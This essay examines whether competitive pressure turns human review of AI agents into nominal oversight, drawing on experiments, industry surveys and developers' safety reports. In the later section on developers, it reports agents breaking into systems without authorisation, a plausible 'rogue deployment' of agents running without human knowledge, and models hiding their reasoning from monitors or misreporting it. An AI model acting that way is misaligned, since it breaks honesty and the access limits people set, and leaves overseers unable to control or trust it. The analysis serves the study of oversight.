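Whether a reviewer is a liability sponge depends on what a competent person could have done with the same time and information. According to Data & Society, that person needs to know the agent's limits, see clearly enough what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. Agent builders often concentrate on intervention because adding an approval prompt is easier than explaining clearly what the agent has done, but the prompt is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell when to intervene.

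### What competition adds

These experiments involved no rival firms, yet participants missed most silent faults and testers let most dangerous commands through. Oversight in name only would therefore be common even without competition to adopt less-supervised agents.

Competition can weaken oversight by giving each reviewer more to do. The recruitment agency might start with two reviewers and 120 recommendations a day, which would give them eight minutes for each recommendation. If it then took on twice as many applicants to keep up with a rival, they would have four minutes. If it also dismissed one reviewer to match the rival's fees, the remaining reviewer would have two minutes. A trained person with authority to override the agent would still review every recommendation, so the agency's paperwork would hardly change.

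It is hard to say how many more errors this would let through. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so the comparison overstates the benefit of checking for longer.

People describe the pressure in interviews. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that rushing made them "more mindless because I just need to get it done". Another said that people who don't use AI tools "will be behind, because others are using AI tools". Both were talking about their own habits, but a manager could easily reason the same way.

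Anthropic reports that among its business customers who adopted auto mode, in which an AI check replaces most approvals, users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). Auto mode may not have caused all of that increase, because the users who switched may already have been more productive. Still, a firm that sees a rival producing 25% more has a reason to copy it, and its staff then have 25% more code to review or approve without checking.

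Competition among developers can also affect deployers that have no rivals. Data & Society argues that the market often rewards agents that finish work seamlessly over agents whose work is easy to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. A tax office that buys a popular agent may therefore get one that is hard to supervise, even though it has no competitors.

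But a firm without rivals may also cut reviewers. Competition can also improve oversight if a developer wins customers by replacing approvals that catch few problems with a check that catches more. None of these studies compared firms with many rivals to firms with few, so they can't precisely separate the effect of competition from other causes. Most plausibly, limited attention makes oversight weak to begin with, and competition weakens it further by giving reviewers more work and less time.

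### Designs that might keep oversight effective

Asking for fewer approvals, at better moments, might reduce the fatigue. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. People seem to read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested this more directly by having 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies, which differed in how users delegated work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not help people as much in stopping such an action once it became visible. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement isn't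 enough by itself, because people also have to recognise when their judgement is needed.

Approving a plan may prevent some errors, but it doesn't replace a person who can step in. Approval also protects people only if the agent follows the plan, as the developers in the interviews tended to assume it would. Permission limits could enforce parts of the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that people oversee the terms an agent works under and change them as it works, instead of approving individual actions.

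*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends matching human review to risk, as the Singapore Consensus does. It also recommends that deployers set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceeded that limit, the deployer would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. The limit would stop the recruitment agency from doubling its volume without adding staff, which is also why a firm racing its competitors is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

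Anthropic's automatic check, a form of AI-assisted review, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not become less effective as sessions went on. If people and the check made unrelated mistakes, having people approve each command as well would raise the share blocked only to about 90.5%. But the check can fail badly on other kinds of danger. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version missed 81% of the risky actions in a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios.

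Like AI, a better interface can make review easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface that reduced the time people took to find an agent's errors. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can make up for an exhausted reviewer or one who doesn't understand the work.

Auditors review an agent's work afterwards, so they don't have to keep pace with it. An auditor who compared thousands of the recruitment agency's recommendations could find the bias that its reviewer couldn't see. Data & Society advises deployers to secure access to an agent's logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt the agent. An audit is much less useful when the harm is immediate and permanent, as when an agent deletes a database and its backups.

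To protect attention and skill, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also say reviewers shouldn't benefit personally from approving the agent's work. These ideas draw on research into other kinds of work, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report testing them on people who oversee agents. Reid and colleagues would leave some decisions entirely to humans, which gives staff practice on real cases. All of this takes working time that a competitor could save.

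A rule could remove that advantage by requiring every deployer to show that its overseers can do the job. The World Economic Forum article calls for "a demonstrated ability to override the system", not just the presence of a reviewer. Reid and colleagues would measure this by planting errors, as in the pay scheme that Yin and colleagues proposed, and counting how many of them reviewers catch under their normal workload. The recruitment agency could plant 50 bad recommendations among the roughly 5,000 that its reviewer sees in a month. If she caught only seven, the agency's oversight would be nominal, even if its paperwork looked good. A firm that cut its reviewers' time too far would risk failing the test, whatever its rivals did.

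The score would depend heavily on which errors the tester planted. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed between 8% and 75% of silent faults, depending on the task, so a firm that chose its own errors could pass by choosing easy ones. An outside tester who knew the work well could choose the errors instead and keep them secret. Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring to surveil staff or judge their performance.

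## How much supervision adopters keep in practice

Planting errors for a deployer's reviewers to catch would show how well they do their job. Finding out whether the deployer still asks a person to approve anything is easier, and several companies have surveyed managers about this. Their results conflict, and those of two surveys from the summer of 2026 differ even on whether human approval is becoming rarer.

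### Two surveys with opposite trends

JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?* (July 2026) reports the steepest decline in supervision. JumpCloud, which sells software for managing the access rights of employees and AI agents, found that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11% to 26%.

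By contrast, VentureBeat, a technology news site, found a shift towards keeping human approval. It asks whether organisations let agents change production systems, the live software that staff and customers use, based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or were preparing to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

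| | JumpCloud | VentureBeat |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 IT leaders in the US and UK, at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees that mainly use Google Workspace | 140 volunteers from the site's readers and survey panel, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents |
| Actions covered | "High-risk" AI actions | Certain changes to live software, including those by low-risk agents |
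| What counts as less supervision | Allowing the actions now without human review | Allowing the changes now without human review, or preparing to within 12 months |
| Period compared | Six months to mid-2026 | July to August 2026 |
| Who ran it | A seller of controls for AI agents | A news site surveying its own audience |

JumpCloud says in a note on its method that the trend is only "directional", because the wording, the answer options and the mix of respondents changed between surveys. With 800 respondents, a fall of 15 percentage points is too large to be chance, but the new wording could account for much of it. The press release, JumpCloud's *Most Organizations Have Abandoned Human AI Oversight* (2026), omits this caution. Its headline is also too strong, because another 44% of organisations relied on automated review after the event, which may still pass suspicious cases to a person.

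In a separate JumpCloud (2026) survey published in May, 24% of organisations already let agents take high-risk actions with no human supervision. If the surveys are comparable, autonomy hardly grew between spring and summer, and most of the rise from 11% either happened earlier or resulted from the change in wording.

"High-risk" is also a broad term here. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), a post on the company's blog, explains that it means actions inside critical databases, production environments and communication platforms. That would include deleting a customer database, and might include posting a routine message to staff.

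VentureBeat's respondents volunteered, and even in a random sample of 118 people, a result of 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points. The July and August respondents were also separate groups. The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), which should have raised the August figure rather than lowered it, because in July such people were keener than the rest on unreviewed changes.

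VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the share at 66% in an earlier wave, so it went from 66% to 75% and then to 56% over the three waves. In the first wave, 34% of organisations already allowed unreviewed changes and 33% were preparing to. In August, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed them and 24% were preparing to. If the first-wave figures also include organisations without such agents, the comparable August figures are 27% and 20%. On either basis, most of the decline between the first wave and August was in plans rather than current practice.

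So both surveys can be right. Suppose a retailer stops requiring approval in the spring for each edit its agent makes to customer records. In August it drops a plan to let a second agent release software updates without approval. JumpCloud's question would record the first decision and VentureBeat's the second. The current level of unsupervised use looks more trustworthy than either trend. In both surveys, roughly a quarter to a third of organisations already let agents do something consequential without a person checking first.

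### What other surveys and usage records add

Other surveys' estimates of autonomous use range from 13% to 60%, depending on the question. The security company Darktrace found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions by itself in their security operations centre, while 70% required human approval. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that 13% of organisations rely only on fully autonomous agents. In *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), by Caylent, 59.5% of 200 senior leaders at large American and Canadian organisations, the kind to which Caylent sells cloud services, said they already ran agents "autonomously in production". Caylent's figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because an agent that worked alone for an hour and then waited for a person to approve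 the result could fit that description.

Managers may also be wrong about their own organisations. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives believed their AI had high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) reports that nearly half of corporate AI use happens on personal accounts that IT departments can't see. IT leaders therefore can't describe the approval settings on those accounts.

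*Measuring Agents in Production*, an academic study led by Melissa Pan, surveyed more than 300 teams with agents in real use. It found that 68% of the agents took fewer than ten steps before needing a person, according to *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025). The teams kept the work short and simple because they struggled to make their agents reliable and to test whether they were. This suggests that human involvement was still common in late 2025, though an agent could make a large payment in one of those steps, before a person was involved.

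Managers described similar caution. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 39% restricted agents to supervised uses or less important processes (Fortune, 2025). Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato sponsored the survey. Both studies are nearly a year old or older, which is a long time for this technology, so they are more useful as a starting point than as a picture of current practice.

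Usage records log what people did, so they don't depend on managers' memories. In Anthropic's records, experienced users automatically approve more of an agent's actions but also interrupt it more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, rather than giving up supervision.

The records cover only one developer's customers, many of whom write software, and don't show whether a colleague reviews the code later. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code. If most users keep defaults, as the developers in the AutoGen study did, the number of human approvals will fall sharply, even at firms that never decided to supervise less.

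### Is competition the reason?

A measured fall in supervision wouldn't by itself show that competition caused it. Knowing what managers were trying to achieve would help determine whether it did.

In a survey of more than 200 companies in India by the consultancy EY and the Confederation of Indian Industry, 91% of executives said speed of deployment was the biggest single factor in their decisions to buy generative AI, according to Business Today. This fits the idea of a race, but the question was about how soon a tool is running, not how closely anyone will supervise it afterwards. A company with no rivals might also want its software quickly.

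Other surveys find nearly the opposite. CrewAI's *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026) surveyed 500 senior executives at large companies about their top criterion for choosing an agent platform. Security and governance came first, at 34%, and time-to-value and return on investment came last, at 2%. Jitterbit found that 47% put accountability (security, auditability and guardrails) first. CrewAI and Jitterbit both sell agent platforms that they advertise as well governed, so both benefit from this result. The gap between 91% and 2% is too wide to reflect only a difference between Indian and other executives. Much of it probably comes from the answer options each survey offered.

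A survey of 3,600 managers by the research firm Vanson Bourne asked about competition more directly. It found that 87% wanted faster sign-off on AI to stay competitive (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). But 45% gave priority to governance and only 26% to the fastest possible deployment. This is the best evidence here that managers feel competitive pressure to approve AI faster. It doesn't show how they respond, since a firm can speed up sign-off by hiring reviewers, buying better tools or checking less.

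Competition may also affect whether a firm buys an agent more than how it runs one. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) lists competitive pressure and fear of being left behind among the reasons companies first approved AI tools. Some of those companies are now cutting the tools. Anushree Verma, an analyst at Gartner, blames unclear value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls for the failure of pilot projects. Firms that adopted AI tools because of their rivals can still drop them if they cost too much.

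There are at least three other explanations for a decline in supervision.

One is cost, which is *c* in the two-firm model. Voice&Data's *Agentic AI* reports that 61% of the 173 senior executives in an HCLSoftware survey named operational efficiency as a main driver of agent adoption. But managers under competitive pressure would probably also say "efficiency", so this answer doesn't rule out competition.

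Another possibility is that agents have improved enough to justify more autonomy. Researchers at Princeton who measure agents' reliability find noticeable progress on safety and on calibration, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate. They find little progress on consistency or on agents' ability to tell which tasks they will get right. An inconsistent agent is poorly suited to unsupervised work because its past success on a task is weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next attempt.

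Among the organisations JumpCloud rates as most advanced, 35% allow high-risk actions without human review, compared with 21% of the least advanced. JumpCloud suggests that advanced teams feel able to do this because they have stronger controls. Yet the average organisation had adopted only 3.1 of ten recommended governance and security practices, and in the May survey 55% had no central switch for cutting off their agents' access. The May survey also found human approval in 48% of deployments at the testing stage but only 29% of those in key business operations. If firms matched approval to risk, it would be more common in key operations than in testing, unless the agents had already performed reliably in tests.

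The third explanation is convenience. Krishna suggests that teams quietly remove approval steps once these feel like a bottleneck. This can happen without any competitors, but in a survey it would look the same as the effect of competitive pressure.

Failures could push firms back towards supervision, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of organisations that test agents before release said that at least one AI product had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. The July figure was 49%, according to Renascence. But Renascence also reports that in July 85% of the companies "burned" by an AI mistake were moving to cut human review, compared with 75% of all organisations with agents. If that is right, either these companies had not become more cautious after their failures, or they had lost faith in their reviewers as well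 as their tests.

OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This news may have frightened managers more than their own failures did. Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish why managers became more cautious.

### How AI developers supervise their own agents

If competition reduces supervision, the effect should be easiest to find among AI developers, because they compete intensely and use their most capable agents internally.

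Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean ethical oversight that formally exists but has little influence on decisions. The study codes public documents and news reports for what oversight structures each company had, whether those structures could change a decision, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what the outcome was.

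Frimpong concludes that the visible structures for responsible AI at all four companies had less authority than their visibility suggested. Google spread responsibility over many departments and dismissed two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. OpenAI lost prominent safety researchers amid disputes over the pace of deployment. Meta tended to react to problems after release. Frimpong found less open conflict at Microsoft, which had the most developed procedures, but argues that it faced the same pressure.

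This is nominal oversight at the level of a whole company, and the pattern is plausible. But the study can't show that competition caused it, because Frimpong selected companies that had both strong competitive pressure and a documented controversy, leaving none with weak competition for comparison. One researcher did all the coding, without interviews or internal records. The study also covers AI development in general, not how staff supervise agents.

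Safety policies offer more direct evidence, because some of them mention rivals. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. The clause makes sense for OpenAI, since its restraint achieves less once a rival has released something just as dangerous. But a software company that stops reviewing code because it thinks a competitor has stopped is following the same reasoning.

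Anthropic seems to have moved in a similar direction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its rivals do, so competition would be expected to weaken it. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

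In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with some access to how the companies supervise them internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months as they improved.

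The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone being told. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report is therefore more likely to overstate the companies' supervision than to understate it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company supervises its own agents. Automated systems review much of the agents' work after it is done, while isolated environments, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes can block actions beforehand. This mix resembles the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also disclosed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

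Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) as low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

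The reviewers had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their reason for agreeing matters more to the dispute about oversight than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and supervision has to improve to keep the risk from rising.

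The models are improving quickly. A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. During METR's assessment, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would speed up while calling for everyone to slow down, but Anthropic might also have sped up without any rivals, because its AI had become more useful for research.

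Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote misleading accounts of it. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

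An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Both replies describe restraint that competition alone would not produce. The article's sources are anonymous, and their fear about executives is a prediction, so the article is better evidence of a problem with control than of competition's effect on control.

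Mills describes a proposal to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This might protect the public from misuse, but it would also leave the developer's staff as the main supervisors of the most capable agents, with no customers or insurers able to notice a failure. Anthropic's spokesperson made the related point that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

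Developers sometimes tighten supervision after failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after it disclosed break-ins by its agents. The company attributed the break-ins partly to poor operational security.

### The measurement that would settle it

None of these sources follows the same firms over time while recording what their rivals do. A study that did so could separate competition from the other explanations.

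It would need to record, for each task, how many consequential actions a person approved beforehand, how long they spent on each, and how many planted errors they caught. It would also need the agent's failure rate, to allow for improvements in the agent. To measure competition, it could record when a direct rival cut its approvals and whether the firm knew. To measure legal exposure, it could record which duties applied and what share of any damage the firm would have to pay.

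Suppose 200 recruitment agencies each require human approval for 80% of their AI agents' recommendations. Half of them then learn that a close rival has cut its approvals, and within a year they require approval for only 50%. The other half, which use the same AI agents, require it for 70%. Convenience, cost and better agents could explain the 10-point fall that both groups share. Competition would explain the other 20 points in the first group, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

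Researchers could use the EU's oversight duties to test whether the law protects oversight from competition, because the duties will cover agents that screen job applicants but usually not those that process invoices. They could compare both kinds of agent at the same firms, before and after the duties take effect. If the optimistic argument is right, a firm should respond when a rival cuts supervision by reducing approvals for invoices but not for job applicants. If approvals for job applicants hold steady but reviewers catch fewer planted errors, the law has kept the approval step in place without keeping the review effective.

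Firms would have reason to refuse to take part, because their approval settings are commercially sensitive and the results could be used against them in court. If participation were voluntary, the firms with the weakest supervision would be the most likely to drop out, as METR's participants were free to do. A regulator or statistical office that could require answers and had to keep them confidential would get a more reliable result.
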